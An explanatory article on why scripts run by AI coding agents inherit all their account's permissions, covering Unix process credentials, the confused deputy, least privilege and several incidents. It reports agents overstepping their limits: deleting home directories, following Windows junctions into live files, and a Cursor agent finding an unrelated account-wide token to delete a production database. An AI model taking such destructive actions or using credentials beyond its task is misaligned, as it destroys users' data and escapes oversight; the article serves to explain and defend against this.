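# Inherited permissions in script execution, and why reviewing AI-generated scripts before they run often fails

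## What happens when an AI agent runs a script?

A script is a program in text form that another program, its interpreter, reads and carries out. People write scripts for small jobs such as renaming a folder of photographs or copying a database every night. A script normally runs with every permission of the account that runs it, regardless of its purpose, so a script written to count the rows of a table could also delete them if it contained one more line. Programmers have accepted this for decades, partly because the person who ran a script had usually written it or at least had the chance to read it. That is less often true with AI agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task by issuing commands, reading the results and choosing the next command. It may write a script and run it within seconds, before anyone has looked at it.

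Suppose an employee of a small online shop has an agent running on a work laptop and types, "tell me which customers have not logged in this year". The employee wants a list of names and expects nothing in the shop's records to change.

### From the sentence to the database

The sentence goes to a language model, which produces only text. Other software, called the harness, carries out the agent's commands and applies permission rules to them. Anthropic describes its own coding agent this way: "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it." The programmer Willison gives a toy example about the weather in *How coding agents work*. The opening instructions tell the model to write a request in a set form whenever it needs a forecast. When the model includes this request in its reply, the harness finds it (probably by searching for the pattern), runs the matching function and adds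 the result to the conversation. The model then continues from the longer text. Most coding agents have a dozen or more of these functions, known as tools, and the most powerful ones run code or terminal commands.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On each pass, the model either requests a tool or writes a message to the user, and the harness repeats the cycle until the model writes a message. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls, so one sentence from the employee can trigger many commands that the employee never typed.

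In the shop's case the agent might begin by listing the files in the project folder and reading a few of them. These show that the customer records are in a database on another machine, and that the shop's website connects to it through a setting named `DATABASE_URL`. The agent then writes a short script in the Python language and saves it as `inactive.py`:

```python
import os, psycopg

with psycopg.connect(os.environ["DATABASE_URL"]) as db:
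    rows = db.execute(
        "SELECT name, email FROM customers "
        "WHERE last_login < '2026-01-01'"
    ).fetchall()
    for name, email in rows:
        print(name, email)
```

The script reads the database's address and password from `DATABASE_URL`, sends the database one SQL query, and prints the names and email addresses the query returns. The agent runs the script with the command `python3 inactive.py`.

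The harness passes this command to a shell. The Open Group, which publishes the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, defines a shell as a program that "interprets sequences of text input as commands". The shell starts the Python interpreter, which opens `inactive.py` and carries out its instructions. A running program is a process, so there are now at least three: the harness, the shell and the interpreter. A short request can start many more. *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, lists the processes behind a two-sentence request to fix a small bug and run the relevant checks. The harness started six shell commands: a search, a partial test run, a comparison of file versions, two code checkers and a full test run.

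The operating system is the first part of the machine to check whether the script may do what its text contains. A process that needs to open a file or a network connection has to request this from the operating system, which decides based on who owns the process. Reiher's *Authentication*, a chapter of an operating systems textbook, compares this to being asked to pick up milk on the way home, which most people would do for their partner but not for a stranger in the street.

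For a computer, "whom" usually means a user account, which the system represents by a number. Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)* explains that each Linux process carries such numbers and that the kernel, the core of the operating system, uses them to determine what the process can access. Each file has permissions that set which accounts may read, write to or run it. A new process takes the number of the process that started it, so the script's process carries the employee's number. Python can therefore read `inactive.py`, since the employee can. It could also read the employee's private documents or overwrite the source code of the shop's website.

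The database is on a different machine, where the laptop's account numbers don't apply. To get in, the script needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that shows another system whom a program is acting for. Here the credential is part of `DATABASE_URL`, an environment variable. Environment variables are named pieces of text that a process holds in memory and normally passes to the processes it starts. The harness inherited `DATABASE_URL` from the employee's terminal, and the script inherited it from the harness. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends storing secrets in environment variables or a dedicated vault rather than in project files, which an AI tool might read and send to the model's provider. This helps prevent leaks, but it doesn't keep the password from the script, which needs it to reach the database.

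The database accepts the password, runs the query and returns the rows. The script prints them and ends. The harness adds this output to the conversation, and the model writes its answer, perhaps that 212 customers have not logged in since January. The whole sequence may take less than a minute.

A running program's execution context is the account, credentials, environment variables, files and network access available to it. For `inactive.py`, that context is large. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes agents on a user's own machine as operating with the user's privileges.

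### Intent, text and permission

What the employee intended, what the script says and what the running process has permission to do are easy to confuse. The employee wanted to get a list without changing anything, and the script contains a query that reads data. But the process has permission to do whatever the employee's account allows on the laptop and whatever the website's account allows in the database. A website's database account can often change and delete records as well as read them, because the website needs to do so.

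The script above already differs from what the employee intended, although the difference is harmless. A customer who registered but never logged in has no login date. SQL treats a comparison with a missing value as neither true nor false, so the query skips this customer, who belongs on the employee's list. Because the query is valid, neither the interpreter nor the database reports an error, and the employee gets an incomplete list without any warning.

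The distance between text and permission is greater. Suppose that the script had sent one more query over the same connection:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2026-01-01'
```

If the script had been written to delete customers, the command to start it would still have been `python3 inactive.py`. The interpreter would have passed on the new query just as it did the old one, and the operating system would have carried the traffic over a connection that was already open. The database would have confirmed that the account was allowed to delete customers, then deleted them. The process had that permission even when its script only read data. The risk is more than hypothetical, since Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files.

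When a script runs, the machine limits it only through permissions. In the POSIX definition from The Open Group, permissions determine "the privilege necessary to access or manipulate the object". They specify who may access an object but don't record the reason for access. The interpreter follows the script's text, which determines what the process attempts, but the permissions determine which attempts succeed.

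If the employee had added "and don't change anything", the model would probably have been more likely to write a script that only reads, but the script would have had the same permissions. Anthropic states in its Claude Code documentation that instructions in a prompt shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what the harness allows.

The harness can refuse to start a command, but it applies its command rules to the command the agent issued, in this case `python3 inactive.py`. Once the process is running, its requests go to the operating system without passing through the harness. The slides from UT Austin describe the same division of work, in which the model chooses a step, the harness checks it against policy, and the operating system or an outside service carries it out with ordinary permissions. Nothing changes on disk until the harness runs the tool, so the last chance to compare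 the script's text with the intention behind it is just before then.

### Two claims

Warnings about agents tend to combine a claim about permissions with a claim about oversight. For example, OWASP observes that many developers run agents with automatic acceptance switched on, so the agent has the developer's full permissions and minimal human oversight. The permissions claim is about how computers work, while the oversight claim needs evidence about how people and products behave.

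The first claim is that a script receives all permissions of its execution context. That context need not include everything the employee can do. OpenAI's Codex, for instance, has a sandbox mode setting that determines where the agent's commands can write and whether they can reach the network. A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits the files, network and system calls a program can use. In a sandbox with no network access, `inactive.py` would have failed when it tried to connect to the database. The claim would still hold, because the script would have received every permission in its context, which would not have included network access.

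The second claim is that review before execution no longer makes up for such broad permissions when agents write the scripts. The obvious objection is that a harness can still pause and ask the user to approve or refuse an action, a request called a permission prompt. An example in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, and options that include approving it once, approving it and similar commands from then on, and refusing. In the shop's case, the employee might see "List inactive customers" above the command `python3 inactive.py`.

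Neither the description nor the command contains the query. Whether the employee has seen it depends on the product and its settings. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's Manual mode requires approval for most file edits and most shell commands, so a separate prompt would appear when the agent saved the script. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found that Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let the agent write files in the project folder without approval. With those three, the employee may see only the command. The researchers also point out that a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

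The employee may not be the one who answers permission prompts, either. In recent versions of Claude Code, interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor start in auto mode by default. In this mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that go beyond the request. This permission checker tries to compare a command with the user's intention, but it relies on judgement and doesn't set a fixed limit on the process. Codex sends its prompts to the user by default, but OpenAI also lets users route eligible prompts to a reviewer agent or choose a policy under which Codex never prompts for approval. When Claude Code runs non-interactively with no permission mode set, its latest versions deny any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged for approval in advance.

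So a script can still be reviewed before it runs. The claim that this review often fails has to rest on evidence about how often anyone does it, and how much a person or a model can tell from what the harness displays. Review would matter a great deal to the shop. Claude Code copies a file before editing it so that the user can restore the earlier version, but Anthropic notes that this does not work for actions on remote systems such as databases. If the extra query had run, the shop would have needed a backup of its customer table to undo it.

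## Why does a script receive every permission of the account that runs it?

The customer report script in the shop example could have deleted customers because the programs that started it had permission to. Under permission inheritance, a newly started program receives the permissions of whatever started it, regardless of what the script's text contains.

### Two system calls

On Linux, a shell starts a program with two system calls, which are requests from a process to the kernel. When the shell receives `python3 inactive.py`, it first calls `fork`, which creates a second process as a near copy of the shell. According to the Linux man-pages, this child process gets copies of its parent's user and group IDs. (A group is a set of accounts that share access to certain files.) Two shells therefore run briefly under the employee's account.

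The child then calls `execve` with the path of a program, a list of arguments and a list of environment variables. The kernel replaces the shell's code and memory with those of the Python interpreter. The Linux manual's *execve(2)* calls it "highly misleading" to describe this as executing a new process, because the process stays the same and only the program changes.

This is why a process keeps most of its attributes through the call. The manual lists the exceptions, which are mostly housekeeping such as timers and memory locks. The process's real user ID, real group ID and other group memberships stay the same. Its effective user ID, which governs most permission checks, normally does too.

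Open files carry over too. A process refers to an open file by a number called a file descriptor, and the file stays open through `execve` unless a program has marked the descriptor for closing. The child also keeps its parent's working directory. As the Linux manual's *path_resolution(7)* explains, the kernel starts there when it looks up any path that doesn't begin with a slash. A script that writes to `customers.csv` therefore writes to whatever folder the shell was in.

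The environment is slightly different because the caller has to pass it explicitly and could pass an empty list. In practice, shells pass on every exported variable. `DATABASE_URL` reached the script because no program along the way removed it.

The kernel executes `python3`, with `inactive.py` as one of the arguments. A user can also start a script by name if it begins with a line such as `#!/usr/bin/python3`. The kernel then reads that line, starts the interpreter and passes it the script's path. Either way, the process runs an interpreter under the caller's account.

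The set-user-ID mark creates one important exception to inheritance. When a process executes a program file whose owner has set this mark, the kernel changes the process's effective user ID to that of the file's owner. The standard example is `passwd`, which lets ordinary users change their passwords even though only the administrator's account may write to the password file. Linux, like most modern Unix systems, ignores the mark on scripts, so a script still runs with the permissions of the account that runs it. The usual explanation is that the kernel opens the script to read its first line, and the interpreter later opens the same path again to read the rest. An attacker could swap the file in between, and the interpreter would run the substitute with the owner's permissions.

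Windows reaches much the same result with an object called an access token. According to Microsoft's *access tokens* page, Windows creates the token when a user logs on and records the user's account, groups and privileges in it. Every process that runs on the user's behalf has a copy. A program can create a restricted token with fewer privileges, but it has to do so explicitly.

### What the kernel compares

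According to Howells's *Credentials in Linux*, the kernel runs a check when a process tries to act on a file or another object, for example by reading, writing, creating or deleting it. The kernel takes the action and the credentials of both the process and the object, then searches its rules to determine whether the action is allowed.

The rules for an ordinary file are often nine bits, in three groups of three. The first group applies if the process belongs to the file's owner, the second if it belongs to the file's group, and the third otherwise. Each group has one bit for reading, one for writing and one for executing. Suppose an employee owns a source file of the shop's website and may read and write it, while everyone else may only read it. The script's process has the employee's number, so the kernel uses the first group and lets the script write to the file. The administrator's account,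 root, traditionally bypasses these checks.

On Linux, deleting a file normally requires write permission on the folder that holds it, not on the file itself. A script can therefore delete a document that an employee has marked read-only if the account running the script can write to that folder.

This calculation gives the same result for a backup program, a text editor and a faulty script that open the same file for writing under the same account. It ignores comments in the script, such as a note at the top that the script changes nothing. Linux also supports stricter systems, such as SELinux and Smack, which label processes and files and apply rules to those labels in addition to the ordinary check. These systems can set different limits for a web server and the person who maintains it. But an administrator has to write the rules in advance, so a script that an agent has just written has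 none of its own.

A script has every permission of its account, and it can also inherit an open file that the account could not have opened. This is possible because the kernel records the credentials a process uses to open a file. Howells explains that later checks on the open file should rely on that record.

### Keys, roles and tokens

Many credentials for other machines are stored in ordinary files on the laptop. OWASP advises developers to keep agents away from SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other computers, and from the configuration files of cloud command-line tools. The kernel treats an SSH key like any other file that belongs to the employee, and the remote server accepts whoever holds the key. Permission to read a file on the laptop can therefore become permission to shut down a server.

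A cloud machine may have no stored key for a script to find. An administrator can instead attach a role to the machine, and programs on it fetch short-lived credentials for that role from a fixed network address. This is safer than keeping long-lived keys on disk, but any program on the machine that can reach the address can normally get the credentials, so a script running under a very restricted local account may still get every permission the role allows.

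Database accounts are also often called roles, and the customer report script connects using the website's role. If the script had used a separate, read-only role, the extra `DELETE` query would have failed.

Build jobs are perhaps the least visible case. Many software teams use a service that builds and tests their code whenever someone proposes a change, and the service gives each job tokens for the systems it needs. AI agents now run in these jobs, for instance to review proposed changes. According to OWASP, these agents have access to an organisation's secrets and deployment credentials and can write to its code. No employee is logged in, and the job's permissions can be far greater than those of the person who proposed the change, who may be a stranger.

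Applications that run scripts inside themselves also pass on their permissions. The *Script Capabilities* page for ZAP, a tool for testing website security, warns that "Scripts run with the same permissions as ZAP", and that they can start command-line tools and typically reach the same files. In 2017 a researcher found that ZAP leaked the key to its control interface. With the key, the researcher could load and run a script from a publicly shared Windows drive, which ZAP mistook for a local one. Microsoft's *Security and Trust* page for GenAIScript, a tool for writing scripts that use language models, similarly warns that a script can do anything JavaScript can do, including changing files and using the network.

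### Whose rights does a stored script use?

Some databases let users store scripts for others to run, so the database's designer has to choose whose permissions apply. With invoker's rights, a script runs with the permissions of whoever calls it, as an ordinary script does on Linux. With definer's rights, it runs with the permissions of the account that owns it, much like a program with the set-user-ID mark. PostgreSQL defaults to invoker's rights and Oracle to definer's rights, so neither choice is an obvious mistake.

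Claris' *Editing scripts privileges*, a help page for the FileMaker database, describes a script with a step that goes to the salary field of an employee record. If the person running the script isn't allowed to see salaries, that step fails, even if they are allowed to run the script. An administrator can override this and let the script run with full access. After that, only accounts with full access can edit the script, because anyone else who could edit it could use it to do anything.

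Definer's rights, under which a script runs with its owner's permissions, can be the safer choice. An account that can only read the table could own a stored script that returns inactive customers. The shop could then let the employee call that script without giving the employee direct access to the table. Definer's rights become dangerous when the script also takes instructions from the caller.

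### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" about this danger. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run) in a folder called SYSX. To collect statistics on which language features people used, Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write files in that folder, which also contained the company's billing records.

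Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could have refused to write to other folders, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused to write to SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the code was written, and some people had legitimate access to the folder. Protecting only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. Hardy insists that the code for the debugging output had been correct. It "became wrong" when somebody gave the compiler a new permission, even though the code itself hadn't changed. Someone who read only the code would have had no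 reason to object.

Hardy thought the fundamental problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it. It was meant to use the company's authority for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which to use, so both applied to everything it did. Security researchers use the term ambient authority for permission that applies to every action a program takes, without the program specifying which permission it is using.

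Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose which authority it was acting under. Some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files. Hardy preferred capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and permit its use. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user who had none for the billing records could not have made the compiler write to them. Open file descriptors on Unix can partly serve as capabilities. In UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a launcher with little authority of its own opens the debug file and passes the descriptor to the compiler.

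Hardy thought that a better list of who may open which file would not have been enough. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capabilities are fundamentally different, so the choice between them is at least not a matter of taste. According to GNU's *confused deputy* page, the problem comes from separating designation from authorisation. The extra query in the shop example has the same separation, because the script designates the customer table by name but gets permission to delete from it through the connection.

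The customer report resembles a confused deputy only in its ambient authority. All its authority comes from one source, and nobody is tricking it into misusing a permission that the employee lacks. An agent in a build job is much closer to Hardy's compiler, because it may take text from a stranger and credentials from the organisation. OWASP calls this arrangement "confused deputy at scale".

### Least privilege

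Thirteen years before Hardy's paper, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Ambient authority tends to violate this principle. Their main reason for the principle was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege. They compared it with the military's need-to-know rule.

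They also held that a system must check every access to every object for authority. Linux does reasonably well by that standard. The customer report falls short on least privilege, because the system checks it against permissions chosen for a person and a website. Suppose the employee is also the developer who maintains the shop's site, with the usual keys and tools on the laptop, and that the agent runs without a sandbox. The report then needs far less than it gets:

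| | What the report needs | What its process can do |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Read `inactive.py` and Python's own files | Read, change or delete the developer's documents and the website's source code |
| Environment | Read `DATABASE_URL` | Read every variable passed on from the terminal |
| Database | Read three columns of one table | Everything the website's role allows, often including changes and deletions in many tables |
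| Network | Connect to the database | Connect to any address the laptop can reach |
| Stored keys | Nothing | Use any unlocked SSH key or cloud credential to act on other machines |
| Other programs | Nothing | Start any program the developer can run, with the same permissions |

The middle column follows from the request, so someone could write it down before the script exists. That may be worth an afternoon's work for a job that runs every night, but hardly anyone would bother for a script that runs once, for two seconds. This is a large part of why the right-hand column became the default.

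### Why inheritance was a reasonable default

Inheritance lets a computer attribute each action to someone. Saltzer and Schroeder define the user as the person who "assumes accountability for the actions of an executing program". When a person logs in to the systems they describe, the computer labels every resulting process with an identifier for the accountable party. If new processes could drop or swap that label freely, nobody could tell whose program had read a file.

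Inherited permissions also suit general-purpose tools. A copy command has to work on any file its user might name, and the people who wrote it can't know which files those will be, so it runs with the user's permissions. This gives the user no new power, assuming that a person who runs a copy command or their own script could have done the same work by hand, only more slowly.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a borrowed program can use everything in the borrower's domain, meaning all the objects the borrower is authorised to use. The borrower "must have a certain amount of faith in the provider". They said that writing or thoroughly auditing all their own software would be an "unbearable economic burden" for most organisations. They proposed running borrowed programs in a separate domain with access only to what the programs needed. They also suggested that a person with access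 to valuable information could use a second identity, without that access, for unrelated work.

Most people trusted scripts without checking them, often with good reason. For example, at least two members of ZAP's core team review every script that comes with its add-ons. Thousands of people may also run the same version of a popular tool, so if it deletes files, someone is likely to notice and complain.

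A script from an agent is a borrowed program that the employee has less reason to trust. The employee neither wrote it nor chose it from a supplier's catalogue. They did choose the agent, and that can justify some trust in its scripts, much as people trust a good contractor without inspecting every screw. But a popular tool earns its reputation because many people have run the same code, while an agent's script is new each time, and so is the combination of script, folder and credentials. The employee is still accountable for the script because it runs under their account.

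### An audit of a local agent

Agents that people install on their own computers are an extreme case of inherited permissions. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) audits the source code of OpenClaw, an agent that can use the shell, files, browser, stored credentials and messaging applications of whoever launches it. Its harness is a chain of components that build the prompt, parse the model's reply, choose the tool, load add-ons called skills, write to the agent's memory, contact the network and check permissions. Each component runs with the full privileges of the user who started the agent, and no internal boundary contains a fault in any of them.

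The researchers also apply this description of how such agents are built to two others, Nanobot and PicoClaw. If the loader in such an agent runs a skill's setup code before the permission check, the code already has all the permissions of the user's account when the check happens. A sandbox also doesn't help if the component that picks a tool finds it at a path outside the sandbox.

The researchers measured only OpenClaw, which published 602 security advisories between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They recovered usable vulnerable code for 446 of them. Of these, 12 were critical and 134 high in severity. The largest class, with 77 advisories, was authorisation bypass, in which the software lets someone do something they have no right to do. These figures count flaws in one heavily examined project, so they can't show how often users were harmed.

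Zhang and colleagues then tested whether automatic scanners could find such flaws. They used the 229 earlier advisories to write new rules for two scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, and tested the scanners on the 217 later ones. With the new rules added, Semgrep's detection rate rose from 21.7% to 66.8%, and CodeQL's from 13.8% to 75.1%. The scoring was generous, because a scanner counted as catching a flaw if it gave any warning in a file that the eventual repair changed, even if the warning was about something else. On OpenClaw's current code, the new rule sets produced more than 7,000 warnings, and the researchers checked 50 by hand and found that six were correct.

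The rules did worst on flaws that a reader can recognize only by knowing what the code was meant to do. For instance, a list of forbidden addresses that lacks an entry looks like a correct list unless the reader knows what it was supposed to block. With the new rules, the scanners caught between 38% and 50% of these flaws, compared with about 87% of those in which the software followed a misleading file link.

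A shared account can also let one process stop another, including a coding agent. According to Linux man-pages, the kernel uses user IDs to decide whether one process may send a signal to another, and some signals end the process that receives them. Without a sandbox, the customer report script had permission to stop the harness that launched it. If the harness keeps its permission rules in a file that belongs to the employee, the script could have rewritten those rules too.

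## How can a task meant only to read end up deleting data?

The customer report had permission to delete customers, but it contained only a read query. When a task like this deletes data, it does so by accident, usually in one of four ways: a command that appears only to read also writes, a deletion removes the wrong thing, a path points to an unexpected location, or the script connects to the wrong system.

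Few of the incidents below began as purely read-only tasks. The Google Web Accelerator case did, and a backup and an attempt to diagnose a login problem come close. In the others, the user had asked for a change, but not for the deletion that followed. Those cases are relevant because reading tasks often include the same steps. For example, a script that counts records may first unpack an archive into a temporary folder and later delete that folder, and this clean-up can go wrong in the same ways.

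### Commands that read and write

PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN` command shows the steps the database would take to carry out a statement and estimates the work each one involves. People use it to find out why a query is slow. `EXPLAIN` alone doesn't run the statement, but `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs it and measures how long each step takes.

This is harmless if the statement only reads. But suppose the shop's website removes old accounts every January, and the employee asks the agent why this takes so long. The agent might run:

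```sql
EXPLAIN ANALYZE
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < '2026-01-01';
```

PostgreSQL deletes the customers and returns a table of timings. The top line normally shows zero rows, because a deletion returns none, so a hasty reader could think nothing was deleted. PostgreSQL's manual warns that `ANALYZE` executes the statement, and recommends running it inside a transaction and then undoing the changes with `ROLLBACK`. The command needs the same permission as an ordinary `DELETE`, so it works with the website's role and fails with a role that can only read.

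Even a SQL `SELECT` statement, normally used to read data, can change it. The query `SELECT refresh_customer_stats();` calls a function stored in the database, and that function may delete rows. To find out, a reviewer would have to look up the function's definition, which isn't in the script.

A well-known case occurred in 2005, when Google released Web Accelerator, a program that sped up browsing by fetching the pages behind links before the user clicked them. Browsers normally fetch a page with a request called GET, which, under the web's technical standard, should only retrieve information. Many web applications broke this rule by using ordinary links to delete data. One was Backpack, an online organiser made by 37signals. Some people who used Backpack with the accelerator lost pages because the accelerator followed the "delete" links.

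These users had asked only to view a page. The accelerator's requests carried their login cookies, so Backpack treated each deletion as the user's own. The "Are you sure?" prompt didn't help, because it appeared only when somebody clicked the link, and the accelerator requested the address without clicking. Users who lost pages had to rely on the application's owner having backups.

Developers argued about whether Google or the applications were at fault. The applications had broken the standard, but their delete links had caused little trouble while people clicked only the links they wanted. Like the applications, Hardy's compiler became dangerous when something around it changed.

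### A deletion with the wrong target

In January 2015, a Linux user moved the folder for Steam, Valve's game store, to another drive and then started Steam to play games from the new location. Steam's start-up script deleted nearly everything the user's account owned, including the contents of an external drive that held the backups.

Two lines of the script matter here:

```sh
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
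rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

The first line is meant to find the folder that contains the script. `$0` is the path that started the script, perhaps `/home/user/Steam/steam.sh`. `${0%/*}` removes the last slash and everything after it, which leaves `/home/user/Steam`. The shell then runs `cd` to enter that folder. If `cd` succeeds, the command after `&&` prints the folder's full path, which the shell stores in `STEAMROOT`. If `cd` fails, that command doesn't run, so the shell stores an empty string and continues.

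The second line, which comes much later in the real script, is supposed to empty the Steam folder. With an empty variable it works out like this:

| Characters | What they do | Result when `STEAMROOT` is empty |
|---|---|---|
| `rm` | Start the deletion program | Unchanged |
| `-r` | Delete folders with everything in them | Unchanged |
| `-f` | Ask no questions and ignore missing files | Unchanged |
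| `$STEAMROOT` | Insert the variable's value | Nothing |
| `/` | Separate the folder from what follows | `/`, the top of the whole file system |
| `*` | List every ordinary name at that location | `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home`, `/media` and so on |

The quotation marks protect spaces in the path, but the asterisk is outside them, so the shell replaces it with a list of names before it starts `rm`. The usual Linux version of `rm` has a safeguard against deleting `/` itself, but the safeguard doesn't apply here because `rm` receives `/bin`, `/etc`, `/home` and the rest as separate items.

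System programs mostly survived because the user's account had no permission to remove them, but the account could delete the user's documents and the files on the backup drive. Somebody at Valve had apparently recognised the danger, since a comment just above the deletion read `# Scary!`. Writing `${STEAMROOT:?}` instead of `$STEAMROOT` would have made the shell stop with an error when the variable was empty.

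Agents have made similar mistakes with the tilde, `~`, which the shell replaces with the path of the user's home directory. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes a developer who handed routine maintenance to Claude. The agent ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which lists three project folders and then the home directory. The developer lost documents, family photos and years of project files. The command also deleted the Mac's password store, so Claude Code could no longer log in to Anthropic's servers. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` but didn't mark the character as literal, so the shell replaced it with the home directory's path and the agent deleted that directory instead.

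Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a more elaborate case from August 2026. The developer Sebastien Guillemot was annoyed that agents left junk in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary files, and asked Claude for a script that would give each agent its own folder there and clean up afterwards. The model began a safety review of the script. The harness flagged the work as risky and switched to an older model, which ran a test meant to distinguish targets in `/tmp` from targets in the home directory. A variable collision, in which two parts of a program use one name for different values, directed the deletion at Guillemot's home directory. Guillemot lost 700 GB of data and a week's work. Tom's Hardware suggests that the change of model may have contributed, but a single case can't establish that.

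A backup is nearly a read-only task, because it reads the originals and writes only a copy. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it while trying to undo an error.

### The packaging script

In July 2026 a user of the Cursor coding agent asked it to rename two code repositories and produce a zip file for a release. The user's forum post, *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*, shows that the agent ran a script called `package-starter-release.mjs` to do the packaging. The command that started it named a source folder, a format and a version number, but no output folder. The script therefore used its default, which was the folder where the user kept daily notes and projects. Before copying the release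 files, the script ran this line:

```js
fs.rmSync(outDir, { recursive: true, force: true })
```

It deletes the output folder and its contents. Packaging scripts often do this to keep old files out of a new release, and it would have been unremarkable with an empty build folder. The agent had written the script in an earlier session, so the deletion code was already on disk when the user made the request. The permission to delete came from the user's ordinary right to change their own notes.

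The agent then tried to repair the damage by downloading a copy of the notes folder from GitHub. The restored folder looked right, but it contained only the basic structure because the user had told Git, the program that records versions of the files, to leave out personal notes. The user hoped to find older versions of the notes in Google Drive but didn't report recovering them.

A reply on behalf of Cursor called this a known limitation. Cursor's deletion checks look for recognisable file operations and shell commands, but they don't inspect the logic inside a script that the agent runs. The reply advised users to treat scripts from the agent as untrusted and to review them before running them.

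### A path that leads elsewhere

A script can name the right folder and still delete files in another one. On Windows, this can happen through a junction, which is a folder entry that points to a different folder. A program that opens the junction gets the other folder's contents, often with no sign that they are stored elsewhere. Programmers use junctions to make one large set of files available in several places without copying it.

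Suppose `test-env\data` is a junction that points to `project\data`. A script that empties `test-env` by deleting the files in each subfolder would also delete the live project's files in `project\data`. A check that paths stay inside the test folder would pass, because every path the script handles begins with `test-env`. A safer script detects the junction and removes only the pointer.

In September 2026 a developer reported losing a project in this way after asking Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent completed most of the jobs, but one required it to rebuild a testing environment. While doing so, it treated junctions as real folders and followed them into the live files. The French article *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement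 103 secondes* attributes the deletion to a clean-up script the agent had written. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* puts the loss at 48,218 files in 103 seconds, which left the developer little chance to notice and stop it.

The request involved changes, but only to the test environment. The deletion reached the live files because the agent's process could write to them too. It also damaged the project's Git repository, and the developer couldn't recover the file history. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git keeps its history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete or overwrite. Other developers criticised the lack of a remote copy. The press accounts all trace back to a Reddit post that has since been deleted, so the details depend on one person's account.

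The mistake is easy to make because Python's standard test for symbolic links, `os.path.islink`, returns false for a junction, and Python gained a separate test for junctions only in version 3.12, released in 2023. Before version 3.8, Python's own function for deleting a folder tree also deleted the contents of a junction's target before removing the link.

### The wrong system

A script can also run a sensible command on the wrong database. Companies usually test changes in a staging environment, a copy of their systems kept separate from the production systems that customers use. The commands are much the same in both, and often only an address or a credential determines which one they affect.

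PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database on 24 April 2026. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a routine task in staging when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent looked for a credential that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. A single request deleted the production volume, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

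Crane identifies the credential the agent found as a Railway API token that PocketOS had created to add and remove custom web domains, and the published command sends it to Railway's address. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees and says the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind available. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrongly calls it an AWS key, which would be for Amazon's cloud service.

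Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how much choice PocketOS had. Crane says that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted by operation, environment or resource, and that nothing warned PocketOS how much this token could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane seems to have been wrong about environments. The complaint about operations is better supported, because the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists differ in which resources they can access, and nothing in the list suggests that any of them could manage domains without also being able to delete storage.

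Crane at first expected the worst, because Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself and the most recent backup PocketOS could restore was three months old. PocketOS's customers spent a Saturday reconstructing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. But Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April.

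The same deletion would have been less serious if requested through Railway's website, which delayed deletions by 48 hours. Deletion requests sent directly by a program took effect immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to those requests.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Many reports quoted this as a confession. The explanation is plausible, but a language model writes such explanations after the event, and they may not describe what produced the command. The token and the request are much better evidence.

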